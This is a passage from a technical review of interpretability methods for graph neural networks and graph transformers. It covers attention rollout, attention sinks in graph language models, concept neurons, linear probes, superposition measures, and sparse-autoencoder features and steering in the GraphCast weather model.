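An experiment with artificial energies gives stronger evidence. Kreiman and colleagues took realistic molecular shapes and replaced the true energies with a sum of $1/r^\alpha$ over all pairs of atoms, with $\alpha$ set to 1, 2 or 4. They trained a transformer on each version and fitted an exponent to how its attention fell with distance. The fitted exponents tracked the true ones closely ($R^2 = 0.98$). The size of the molecules can't explain this, because the shapes came from the same source each time and only the energy law changed. With little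 data, the fitted values were far from the true ones, but they moved closer as the researchers increased the data and model size.

So the law that governs the data influences the attention pattern. This doesn't establish that the model uses those weights to compute the energy, since the value vectors and later layers could also carry information about distance. A more direct test would be to block attention beyond 12 ångströms in the trained model and measure how much the predicted forces change.

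### What multiplying the layers leaves out

All four of El and colleagues' models have residual connections, which add each node's old state to the result of attention. The product of attention matrices leaves them out. Suppose two nodes attend only to each other in both layers. Then

$$A^{(2)}A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

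so each node seems to draw only on itself. But if each node's value is simply its state, and each layer adds the other node's value to it, the starting values (1, 0) become (1, 1) and then (2, 2). Both nodes end up with equal contributions from each.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction called attention rollout. It averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$ before multiplying:

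$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I .$$

For the two nodes, every entry of $\hat A$ is one half, and so is every entry of the product, which is the right answer.

The difference is just as large in the row of nodes 1–2–3–4. Suppose each node attends equally to its neighbours and not to itself. After two layers, the two methods give these shares for node 2:

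| Source | Plain product | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Node 2 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Node 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Node 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

According to the plain product, node 2 draws mostly on itself and not at all on its neighbours, even though it never attends to itself. Its self-share comes from information that goes to a neighbour and returns. With equal attention to neighbours, no other node can have a larger share than the node itself, because the node's own information can return through every neighbour, while another node's information can arrive only through neighbours they share.

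The diagonals that El and colleagues saw, which were strongest in two-layer models, may reflect real self-attention, but round trips through other nodes can also produce them. The missing residual connections may also help explain why the F1 scores with the distance bias were generally lower in two-layer models, since the plain product can lose direct neighbours. Recomputing the graphs with rollout would show how much of each effect remains.

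El and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying matrices misses nonlinear steps, and rollout doesn't solve that problem. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that normalization and the small network after each attention layer also transform the states, and treats rollout only as a description of how attention spreads information. Rollout also assumes an equal split between the old state and the attention result, which is a poor estimate if the old state is, for example, ten times as long as the vector that attention adds to it.

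Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and compared the effect on the prediction with the attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, it was 0.69 for raw attention and 0.32 for rollout. In a larger model trained to judge the sentiment of sentences, neither method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.13. Rollout fixes an error in the plain product, but researchers still need to check its scores against interventions on each new network.

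### Reference nodes and sinks

El and colleagues didn't test the reference-node hypothesis by intervention. A stripe in the attention matrix shows that many nodes attend strongly to the same node, but not what information they receive from it.

The idea of comparison also fails if every node gives exactly the same weights to the reference nodes and ignores the rest, because the attention result $\sum_j w_j v_j$ is then the same vector for every node and can't help to tell them apart. To classify nodes by comparing them with references, the model would need weights that vary from node to node. For instance, web pages about courses might attend more to one reference and pages about staff more to another. Thresholding removes much of this variation, because it turns every weight above the cutoff into a 1.

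El and colleagues point out that transformers often benefit from extra tokens that all the others can attend to. But a token can receive a lot of attention without contributing much meaning. Researchers have found such "attention sinks" in language and vision models. Attention weights have to add up to one, so some tokens must receive weight even when a head has nothing useful to retrieve.

Evidence from graph language models, a related kind of model, shows that prominence can be misleading. These models convert a graph into a sequence of tokens and pass it to a language model with a written question. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two of them in *When Graph Tokens Sink*. For node classification, LLaGA represents the target node and a sample of its surroundings with 111 graph tokens, including padding tokens to fill any gaps. TEA-GLM uses a GNN to condense the surroundings into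 five tokens.

In both models, a few graph tokens had extremely large values in one or two of their hidden coordinates. Zhang and colleagues called these tokens graph sinks. To measure their importance, they ran separate tests in which they removed the two strongest sinks, removed two random graph tokens that weren't sinks, and swapped two sinks with two other tokens. The table shows node classification accuracy in per cent. Arxiv and the other two datasets are citation networks.

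| | LLaGA: Arxiv | LLaGA: Cora | LLaGA: PubMed | TEA-GLM: Arxiv | TEA-GLM: Cora | TEA-GLM: PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 77.0 | 88.4 | 94.6 | 56.7 | 13.3 | 83.7 |
| Two strongest sinks removed | 77.0 | 88.0 | 95.0 | 56.7 | 13.0 | 83.7 |
| Two other tokens removed | 74.4 | 80.5 | 89.2 | 44.4 | 12.8 | 83.4 |
| Sinks and others swapped | 76.6 | 87.7 | 94.1 | 56.4 | 12.9 | 83.3 |

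Removing the strongest sink tokens barely affected performance, while removing random other tokens sometimes reduced it substantially. This is partly to be expected in LLaGA, because its two strongest sinks were always padding tokens, which contain no information about the graph, whereas a random other token may represent a real neighbour. Removing padding tokens that aren't sinks would be a fairer comparison. TEA-GLM has no padding, but it showed a clear difference only on Arxiv, and its accuracy on Cora was too low for any removal to reduce it much. In LLaGA, the difference shrank to less than two percentage points when the task was to predict missing links.

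Zhang and colleagues defined sinks by their hidden values, not by the attention they received. In TEA-GLM, the sinks were usually the first two tokens, but later tokens often received more attention. The experiment therefore doesn't show that highly attended tokens are unimportant. In LLaGA, however, attention to the padding sinks rose when the graph had fewer real neighbours to fill the sequence, so those weights reflected the amount of padding rather than anything useful in it.

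The same kind of test would work for the reference nodes. A researcher could replace their value vectors with the average value vector over all nodes, keeping the attention weights fixed, and then repeat the test on an equal number of randomly chosen nodes. If the reference nodes were sinks, replacing their values would barely change the predictions. If the model did compare each node with them, replacing their values should change the predictions much more than replacing those of the random nodes. Swapping the values of two reference nodes from different classes should also push predictions from one class towards the other. Researchers have used activation patching in a similar way to confirm what individual attention heads do in transformers that read graphs.

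## Finding which concepts the hidden layers represent

Attention weights show where a layer moves information, but not what a node's state contains afterward. To find that out, researchers take a concept that people understand, such as "this atom is in a carbon ring", and look in the hidden layer for a single neuron, or a direction that combines many neurons, whose activation varies with it.

### Concepts in single neurons

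In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) searched GNNs for neurons that detect concepts. They defined a concept as a property that each node either has or lacks. For each dataset, they started with a short list of concepts, such as "is an oxygen" or "is next to a carbon", and combined them with "and", "or" and "not".

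To compare a neuron with a concept, they choose a threshold and count the neuron as "on" at every node where its value exceeds it. If $C$ is the set of nodes that fit the concept, $N$ the set where the neuron is on, and $b_i$ the neuron's value at node $i$, the score for one graph is

$$\frac{|C \cap N|}{|C \cup N|} \times \frac{\sum_{i \in C \cap N} b_i}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

The first factor is the intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 only if the two sets are identical. The second is the share of the neuron's total activation that the concept captures.

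Suppose a neuron has the values 5, 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0 on six atoms, and only the first three are above the threshold. A concept that fits only the first two atoms has an IoU of 2/3 and captures 9/10 of the activation, so it scores 0.6. A concept that fits only the first and third atoms has the same IoU but captures 6/10 of the activation, so it scores 0.4.

A measure would be misleading if it checked only whether examples of a concept activate the neuron, or only whether the inputs that activate the neuron are examples of the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, meaning dogs or cats. "Dog" would get a perfect score on the first check because every dog activates the neuron, and "animal" would get one on the second because everything that activates the neuron is an animal. Only "pet" gets an IoU of 1, because it passes both checks.

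Xuanyuan and colleagues average the score over the training graphs and call a neuron's best score its interpretability. In a three-layer GIN trained on MUTAG, neuron 50 matched nitro groups and neuron 0 matched carbon rings. In a network trained to distinguish question-and-answer threads on Reddit from discussions, neuron 51 responded to a few users replying to many others. On IMDB-Binary, where the task is to distinguish action films from romances, many neurons had perfect scores for concepts that used only a node's number of neighbours.

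Two of the IMDB neurons show why labelling a single neuron is not enough. Neuron 21 was active at nodes with at most seven neighbours and counted as evidence for action, while neuron 12 was active at nodes with at most five and counted as evidence for romance. If their activations and weights were equal in size, the two would cancel at nodes with five or fewer neighbours, so together they would count only the nodes with six or seven.

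Other neurons were redundant, with at least three in the MUTAG network detecting nitro groups. The researchers found that erasing a neuron was a poor way to measure its importance because others detected the same feature, so they instead measured how much its contribution differed between the classes. Across ten networks each for MUTAG and Reddit, the most important neurons had interpretability scores of only about 0.5, so they weren't the ones with the clearest labels.

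Xuanyuan and colleagues also found that interpretability fell as training went on, which they describe as a trade-off between the two. Two MUTAG networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy but clearly different interpretability. Some of the matches may come from the architecture rather than training. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would test this.

The search can only find concepts built from the starting list, and it keeps just the ten best partial expressions at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) showed in vision models that this kind of search can miss the best match because it can't undo an early choice.

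### Reading properties with probes

A concept spread over many neurons may be undetectable in any single one, so probes use the whole layer. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (*Probing Graph Representations*, 2023) trained two GNNs and four graph transformers to predict an electronic property of molecules. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on 100,000 molecules to predict other properties, including functional groups (small groups of atoms with characteristic chemistry) and three-dimensional shape.

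They scored the functional-group probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random molecule with the group above a random one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. For shape they used $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. They repeated the analysis on networks with random weights.

| Network | Functional groups (AUC), untrained | Functional groups (AUC), trained | 3D shape ($R^2$), untrained | 3D shape ($R^2$), trained |
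|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.91 | 0.93 | no result | no result |
| GIN | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.55 | −139 |
| Graphormer | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.28 | 0.42 |
| GRPE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GraphGPS | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| TokenGT | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The trained transformers beat the trained GNNs, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues took as evidence that transformers learn more chemistry. The functional-group results weaken that evidence, because every untrained transformer also beat the trained GCN. Summing the node attributes alone gave an AUC of 0.84, partly because the attributes record whether an atom is in a ring. The shape results are better evidence of learning, because three of the four transformers improved greatly with training, although none received three-dimensional coordinates.

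The researchers also replaced a nitro group in each molecule with hydrogen and subtracted the new hidden state from the original. The differences pointed in similar directions for different molecules, so the layer responds consistently to the group. But removing a nitro group also makes the molecule smaller, so the shared direction may partly represent size. Removing a different group with the same number of atoms would help distinguish the effect of the nitro group from that of size.

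Later work on crystals also found that how much training helps depends on the property. In *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, Stepurko and Laulainen (2026) used up to 154,875 crystals to probe ORB-v3 and UMA-S, two large networks that predict energies and forces in atomic structures. Compared with random weights, training raised $R^2$ by 0.27–0.30 for the band gap, an electronic property that distinguishes metals from insulators, but by only 0.03–0.06 for density.

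They also found that one probe relied on the orientation in which the database stores each crystal. The probe used all of UMA-S's hidden values to identify a crystal's symmetry class and got an F1 score of 0.90. Its score fell to 0.41 when they rotated the crystals at random, even though rotation doesn't change a crystal's symmetry. A probe restricted to values that stay the same under rotation scored 0.83 before rotation and 0.81 after.

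### What a probe result means

Akhondzadeh and colleagues caution that their probes show which properties can be read from a layer, but not whether the network uses them. Stepurko and Laulainen say the same of their own probes.

When a linear probe recovers a concept from a wide layer, that is only weak evidence that the network learned the concept. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated data with two underlying variables and passed it through untrained networks with random weights. Once the hidden layer had about 100 neurons, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly.

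They suggest also running the prediction backwards, from the variables to the hidden layer. With 1,024 neurons, this gave an $R^2$ of 0.99 for a network trained with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 0.2 for a random one, although ordinary probes did not distinguish the two. A low backward score means the variables account for little of the layer's variation. The network could still use them, since a small signal can affect the output if later weights amplify it.

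*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe can also fail when the information is present but in a form the probe can't read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one neuron stores two independent yes-or-no features, each present 1% of the time, as $h = f_1 - f_2$. No linear probe for $f_1$ can exceed an $R^2$ of 0.5. But replacing negative values of $h$ with zero gives the right $f_1$ unless both features are present, which raises the $R^2$ to 0.99.

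Theory can sometimes settle whether hidden layers represent a concept. *A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) probed a graph transformer for the number of separate pieces and the number of four-node cycles in graphs that plain message passing can't tell apart, like the two triangles and the six-node ring mentioned earlier. Linear and nonlinear probes both failed, consistent with a theorem about what the architecture can distinguish. Adding random-walk positional encodings raised $R^2$ for the number of pieces to 0.51.

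Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels. Probes support only the lowest two: that information is present, and that a given type of decoder can read it. Showing that the network uses a feature requires an intervention, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues left to future work.

### Measuring how much features overlap

A neuron can respond to two features even if the features don't overlap. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both, but either feature can change without affecting the other. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between feature directions.

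Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, measured these angles in GNNs. They used two kinds of direction:

- **Class centroids** are the average pooled states of the graphs that have one label and no others.
- **Probe directions** are the weight vectors of linear probes, which the researchers fitted mainly to node states before pooling.

They kept only features that the network had learned to some degree, which for probes meant an AUC of at least 0.60. They then scaled each of the $k$ directions to length 1 and stacked them as the rows of a matrix.

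The singular values $\sigma_i$ of this matrix measure how far the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank summarizes how many axes the features really use, and the superposition index (SI) is the number of features per axis:

$$\mathrm{EffRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \quad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{SI} = \frac{k}{\mathrm{EffRank}}.$$

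Suppose four features lie along two perpendicular directions, two on each. The non-zero singular values are both $\sqrt2$, so $p_1 = p_2 = 1/2$. The effective rank is $\exp(\log 2) = 2$ and the index is 4/2 = 2. Four perpendicular features would have an effective rank of 4 and an index of 1.

The Welch-normalized overlap (WNO) compares the angles with two reference points. Let $q$ be the average squared cosine over all pairs of features, and $r$ the effective rank rounded up. After rearrangement, the formula is

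$$\mathrm{WNO} = \frac{q - q_{\min}}{1/r - q_{\min}}, \qquad q_{\min} = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{k-r}{r(k-1)}\Big).$$

Random directions in $r$ dimensions have an average squared cosine of $1/r$, and $q_{\min}$ is the Welch bound, the lowest average possible for $k$ directions. A WNO of 0 therefore means the least possible overlap, 1 means the same overlap as random directions, and anything above 1 means more overlap than random directions.

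| Arrangement of four features | EffRank | SI | $q$ | WNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four perpendicular directions | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two perpendicular directions, two features on each | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Four directions in a plane, 45° apart | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Three features on one direction, one perpendicular to it | 1.93 | 2.07 | 1/2 | 1 |

The features coincide in pairs in the second row but not in the third, yet the two rows have identical scores because $q$, like the effective rank, depends only on the singular values. The two measures show how crowded a layer is, but researchers need the individual cosines to see which features share a direction.

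Pertl and colleagues also subtract the average centroid before computing the effective rank of centroids. In the second row, this subtraction would leave a single axis and double the index to 4. With 16 classes the distortion is much smaller (perpendicular centroids have an index of 16/15 instead of 1), but graph-level and node-level scores still aren't strictly comparable.

### Overlap as a layer gets wider

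In the first dataset, PAIRWISE, every graph is a chain of 20 nodes, so graph shape has no effect. Each node has one of 16 types or, 10% of the time, none. A graph belongs to class 5, for example, if two neighbouring nodes both have type 5. Pertl and colleagues trained two-layer GCN, GIN and GAT networks with mean pooling, varied the width of the second layer, and repeated each setting with 16 random seeds.

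As the layer widened, overlap between features fell, rose near a width of 16, and then fell again. The researchers attribute this to two competing effects. Extra width lets the network spread its existing features further apart, but also lets it form new ones, which take up space. The second effect dominates near width 16, until the network stops forming new features.

The method of counting features may exaggerate the bump in the index. A feature is included only when its probe reaches an AUC of 0.60, so if several weak features reached that threshold together, the index would rise even if the features already included hadn't changed.

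In wide networks, the class centroids came close to the ideal arrangement, but node-level features often overlapped at least as much as random directions would. The node probes tested whether a node has a given type and whether it is next to a node of that type, for 32 concepts in total. A layer with fewer than 32 neurons can't give each concept its own perpendicular direction. The loss also doesn't require this, since it depends only on the 16 graph-level answers.

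### Overlap with room to spare

In the second dataset, CONJUNCTION, the label depends on the edges. Each graph contains rings of three to six nodes, and each node's only attribute is its number of neighbours. The network predicts whether the graph has both a triangle and a hexagon, and whether it has both a square and a pentagon. Pertl and colleagues trained three-layer networks, 16 neurons wide, with 250 seeds per architecture. They then probed each node's state for whether the node was in a triangle, square, pentagon or hexagon.

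Most networks had at least one pair of concepts with nearly collinear directions, meaning an absolute cosine above 0.9 (an angle under 26°), even though 16 dimensions have room for four perpendicular directions. The table shows the percentage of runs with such a pair. At graph level, the probes tested whether the graph contained each kind of ring.

| Network | Node level, mean pooling | Node level, max pooling | Graph level, mean pooling | Graph level, max pooling |
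|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8 | 78.8 | 44.9 | 20.2 |
| GATv2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| GIN | 44.4 | 41.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 |

In 15.1% of the GCN runs with mean pooling, all node-level pairs were this close. The pairs that overlapped most often were triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons.

Pertl and colleagues explain this by the way message passing counts walks, which are routes that may revisit nodes. If we ignore the nonlinear steps, $L$ layers compute

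$$H^{(L)} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{L} \tilde A^k X\, \Theta_k,$$

where $X$ holds the node attributes, $\tilde A$ is the normalized matrix of edges, and the matrices $\Theta_k$ contain learned weights. The entries of $\tilde A^k$ add up the $k$-step walks between each pair of nodes. Detectors for rings of similar size have to work from many of the same short walks, so their directions come out similar.

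Each ring in CONJUNCTION joins the rest of the graph at a single node, the junction, and all its other nodes have two neighbours. A node beside the junction can reach it in one step. Going the other way round the ring takes two steps in a triangle, three in a square, four in a pentagon and five in a hexagon. Three layers carry information only three steps, so the node receives information from the junction by the longer route only in the triangle and the square. If the surroundings outside the ring are the same, a node beside the junction therefore gets the same state in a pentagon as in a hexagon.

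This explanation fits the pairs that overlapped. If it is right, deeper networks should separate pentagons from hexagons better, because a fourth layer would bring the pentagon's second route within reach.

The same account could also explain the differences between architectures. GCN's fixed averaging smooths the node states towards a few shared patterns, while GIN applies a small neural network after each sum, which can make the states more distinct again.

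Many of the networks were still highly accurate. The readout can combine small differences between overlapping directions, and the graph-level directions followed the task. In GIN with mean pooling, the direction for "has a triangle" lined up with the one for "has a hexagon", and the first answer requires that combination.

Some of the measured overlap may reflect missing features rather than superposition. A probe with an AUC of 0.60 may detect little more than whether a node is in a ring. If the triangle and square probes both do this, the layer has one general ring feature rather than two features in superposition.

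### Max pooling and single neurons

Rotating all the node states does not change what the readout can use after mean pooling, because the pooled state rotates with them. Rotation does matter with max pooling, which takes the maximum over nodes separately for each neuron.

Suppose one node contains a triangle signal and another a square signal. If each signal has its own neuron, the states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their elementwise maximum is (1, 1), which preserves both signals. Rotating the states by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their maximum is (0.71, 0.71), the same as the first node's state, so the square signal is lost. Max pooling therefore favors giving each feature its own neuron.

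Pertl and colleagues tested this on PAIRWISE with a family of pooling rules ranging from the mean ($p = 1$) to the maximum ($p \to \infty$). They measured alignment by dividing a direction's largest coordinate by its length, which gives 1 for a direction along a single neuron. The minimum score in a layer of $d$ neurons is $1/\sqrt d$, which they mistakenly give as the approximate score of a random direction. With 16 neurons, the minimum is 0.25, and a random direction typically scores about 0.5.

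Alignment generally rose when $p$ went above 1. Changing the final pooling mainly affected graph-level features, while changing how the last layer pools neighbours also affected node-level features. Training partly explains this rise, because the gradient reaching each node is proportional to $|x|^{p-1}$, where $x$ is the node's value. With $p = 4$, a node with the value 3 gets 27 times the update of a node with the value 1, so large values on a single neuron grow fastest.

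Max pooling's benefit for overlap is less certain. In the CONJUNCTION table, it clearly helped GCN, but the node-level changes for GIN and GATv2 are small enough to be chance. At the graph level, max pooling raised the share of GIN runs with near-collinear pairs from 1.1% to 9.2%.

### Solutions that use too few dimensions

Some networks used fewer dimensions than their layers provided. Pertl and colleagues detected this by counting the singular values of the pooled states that were at least one ten-thousandth of the largest. If the count is lower than the number of learned features, some features must overlap, however wide the layer is. The count stayed below the number of features in several PAIRWISE networks, which still classified accurately.

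One cause is the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron's input is negative for every graph, its output is always zero and the layer loses a dimension. This "dead" neuron also gets no gradient that could revive it. Replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU greatly reduced the number of dead neurons.

The other cause is the loss, which is lower when the class directions point away from each other. Three class directions in a plane can be 120° apart, with a cosine of −0.5 between each pair. If one of them tilts out of the plane so that 0.6 of its length lies in a new dimension, its cosine with the others rises to −0.4, and the loss increases. The network has to get past this increase before using the new dimension lowers the loss. During training, small singular values sometimes rose briefly and then fell back, which fits this explanation.

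### Consequences for reading neurons and building circuits

Erasing one concept can also remove part of another if their directions overlap. If the triangle and square directions have a cosine of 0.9, erasing the triangle direction from every node state shrinks the square direction to 44% of its length ($\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}$), so a drop in accuracy would not prove that the network needed the triangle concept. Researchers should measure the cosines between concepts before erasing one, and check afterwards how well a probe can still read the others.

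The same problem affects methods that treat neurons as the parts of a circuit, including the GNN circuit methods covered later. If a neuron responds to both triangles and squares, each of its connections gets a single score that combines the two. Redundant neurons, such as the nitro detectors in the MUTAG network, get separate scores for the same concept unless researchers remove them all together.

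Results also depend on which layer the researcher examines. Features that are well separated in the pooled states may be tangled in the node states, so a clean result after pooling doesn't mean that the message-passing layers are easy to interpret. If the network's design can still be changed, Pertl and colleagues recommend somewhat wider layers, LeakyReLU and pooling closer to the maximum. These choices don't help to explain a network that is already in use.

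These results come from networks with two or three layers and a few dozen concepts at most, all chosen in advance. Pertl and colleagues studied the geometry of the directions without intervening on them, so their results don't show which features the networks use. In a network trained on real molecules, nobody has a complete list of the features, so the superposition index would count only those that someone thought to probe. Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove the need to choose concepts in advance by learning a dictionary of directions from the hidden states without labels.

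## Extracting and changing features in the GraphCast weather model

Much of the work on sparse autoencoders in GNNs uses GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind whose forecasts rival those of traditional physics-based systems. Weather is a convenient test case because researchers can check a candidate feature against detailed records of where each hurricane was and how strong it became.

GraphCast takes two states of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the change over the next six hours. For longer forecasts, it takes its own predictions as input. It has 36.7 million parameters. An encoder transfers the weather from a latitude-longitude grid to a mesh of 40,962 nodes, 16 message-passing layers update the nodes' states, and a decoder turns the final states back into wind, temperature, pressure and other variables. Each node's state has 512 neurons.

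The mesh starts as an icosahedron with 12 nodes. Its designers refined it six times, each time splitting every triangular face into four, and kept the edges from every stage, so some nodes have long edges as well as short ones. The mesh is the same for every forecast, so each node always represents the same place. Researchers can therefore average a node's values over many years, which they can't do with the atoms of different molecules.

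### Learning the dictionary

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast's node states. If $h_i$ is the state of node $i$ at some layer, the autoencoder computes

$$a_i = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h_i - b)\big), \qquad \hat h_i = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a_i + b .$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives every dictionary entry a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which all have length 1, are the feature directions. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$ to bring the reconstruction $\hat h_i$ close to $h_i$.

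For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), $k = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the state. The state (3, 4) gets scores of 3, 4 and 5, so only the third feature stays active, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces the state exactly. The state (3, 0) gets scores of 3, 0 and 1.8, so only the first feature stays active. The first neuron has the value 3 in both states, but a different feature is active in each.

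The main autoencoder was trained on layer 8, halfway through the network. It had 4,096 dictionary entries, at most 32 of which could be active at a node. To collect training data, MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for a single step on 40 years of six-hourly data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. This gave 2.39 billion node states per layer. An extra term in the loss trained "dead" entries, which had not been active for five million node states, to reconstruct what the other entries missed.

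### What the features respond to

Many features follow a daily or yearly cycle. One is active over dry land in the early morning, another over rainforests during the day, and a third over deserts as surface heating moves with the seasons. Globally averaged activations also peak twice a day and twice a year, because a feature that responds to daylight or winter does so on one side of the planet and then on the other.

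Two features track the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. Sea ice is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it from other variables, though they note that they have shown only a correlation. A simpler possibility is that the features represent cold polar ocean in a particular season. GraphCast also receives the time of year and each node's position, and ice grows and shrinks on a regular schedule, so such features would match the ice curve well. Checking whether the features still track the ice in years when there was much less than normal for the date would help distinguish the two explanations.

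To find a feature for tropical cyclones, the researchers used maps from 2019–2021 on which people had marked the storms. They trained a separate probe on each feature to predict whether a node was inside a cyclone. The probe on feature 3243 did best, with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. The feature was active in all the major cyclone regions and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida.

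The gap between 0.48 and 0.01 probably overstates how much better the feature is. Only about one node in 10,000 was in a cyclone, but the probe's training loss gave cyclone and non-cyclone nodes equal total weight. Suppose a single-neuron probe classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would produce about 500 false positives for each correct detection, giving an F1 score of about 0.004. A feature that is zero almost everywhere avoids most of those false positives. A probe on all 512 neurons together would measure how much cyclone information the layer contains, which the single-neuron score doesn't.

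For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the best single neuron scored 0.30, close to the features' scores. For blocking events, in which a high-pressure system stalls, no feature in any dictionary scored above 0.1.

### What training added

MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights, and its features had daily and seasonal peaks too. Such peaks therefore aren't evidence that GraphCast learned anything about days or seasons, because these rhythms are already in the weather data and survive random processing. The random network's most active features mainly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's looked more like weather patterns. They made this comparison by eye, using 20 features from each network. They didn't report cyclone or sea-ice scores for the random network, so we don't know how much of either result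 comes from training.

A different question is whether another autoencoder would find the same features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five at each of GraphCast's 16 layers, changing only the random seed within a layer, and compared them with the records of 205 cyclones. At layer 8, the leading feature's median F1 score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five. (They measured the overlap between active nodes and the storm directly, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with 0.48.)

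Each of the five dictionaries had a feature that located cyclones, but its lead over the next-best feature was 0.308 in one dictionary and only 0.027 in another. In one dictionary, the feature that best matched the storms' positions was not the one that best matched the shape of their pressure fields. Feature numbers are also arbitrary. Feature 1710 is the Arctic sea-ice feature in MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary and a cyclone-related feature in one of Liu and colleagues'. It is therefore safer to say that layer 8 contains a readable cyclone signal than that GraphCast has "a cyclone feature".

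### Features tied to the mesh

Some features are active at the same mesh nodes regardless of the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette called them "grid-locked" and described them as spurious. They probably arise because the network processes nodes from the early stages of the mesh differently, since those nodes have more and longer edges than the others.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same autoencoder to test whether these features matter. They shifted the weather east or west by several angles and found six features that stayed on the same nodes at every angle instead of moving with the weather. Setting one of them to zero throughout a 48-hour forecast raised the error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of forecast skill, by 1.50 metres, or 19%. Removing a land-related feature with a similarly fixed pattern and similar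 coverage had almost no effect. Many of the other features fixed to the grid had smaller effects than the first.

A dictionary search that keeps only the features a meteorologist would recognize could therefore miss others that the forecast depends on. But the 19% doesn't show that the grid-locked feature carries information about the weather. Since it is always active at the same nodes, later layers may rely only on its nearly constant value. Replacing the feature with its average at each node would show whether the forecast depends on how the feature varies or only on that constant value.

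### Strengthening and weakening a hurricane

To find out whether the cyclone feature affects forecasts, MacMillan and Ouellette changed it while GraphCast was running. They multiplied its activation by $1+\gamma$ at layer 8 and left everything else alone, including the part of each state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This amounts to adding a multiple of the feature's direction $w$ to the state:

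$$h_i' = h_i + \gamma\, a_{i}\, w ,$$

where $a_i$ is here the activation of the cyclone feature at node $i$. They made this change at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, starting on 28 August 2021 as the storm began to intensify rapidly. They tried $\gamma$ = ±0.05, ±0.1 and ±0.5.

Higher settings gave stronger winds and lower central pressure. The largest increase produced a runaway, unphysical storm, but with the other settings Ida kept roughly to its path and weakened over land. The paper shows results only for Ida, though it reports that every other cyclone the researchers tried responded similarly.

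They then checked whether the altered forecasts obeyed the laws of physics. Two checks apply throughout the atmosphere: pressure has to fall with height at a rate that matches the weight of the air, and air that flows together horizontally has to rise or sink. Both held approximately, as they do in ERA5 itself. The third is specific to cyclones. The inward push from the pressure difference has to balance the forces on the circling air:

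$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v ,$$

where $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the wind speed around it, $g$ gravity and $f$ a number that depends on latitude. At Ida's latitude, a wind of 40 m/s at 50 km from the eye needs a pressure term of about 0.035 m/s². If the wind rises by 10%, the pressure term has to rise by 20%. For the intermediate settings, the wind speeds calculated from the pressure field agreed closely with those in the forecast, so wind and pressure had changed together in the right proportion.

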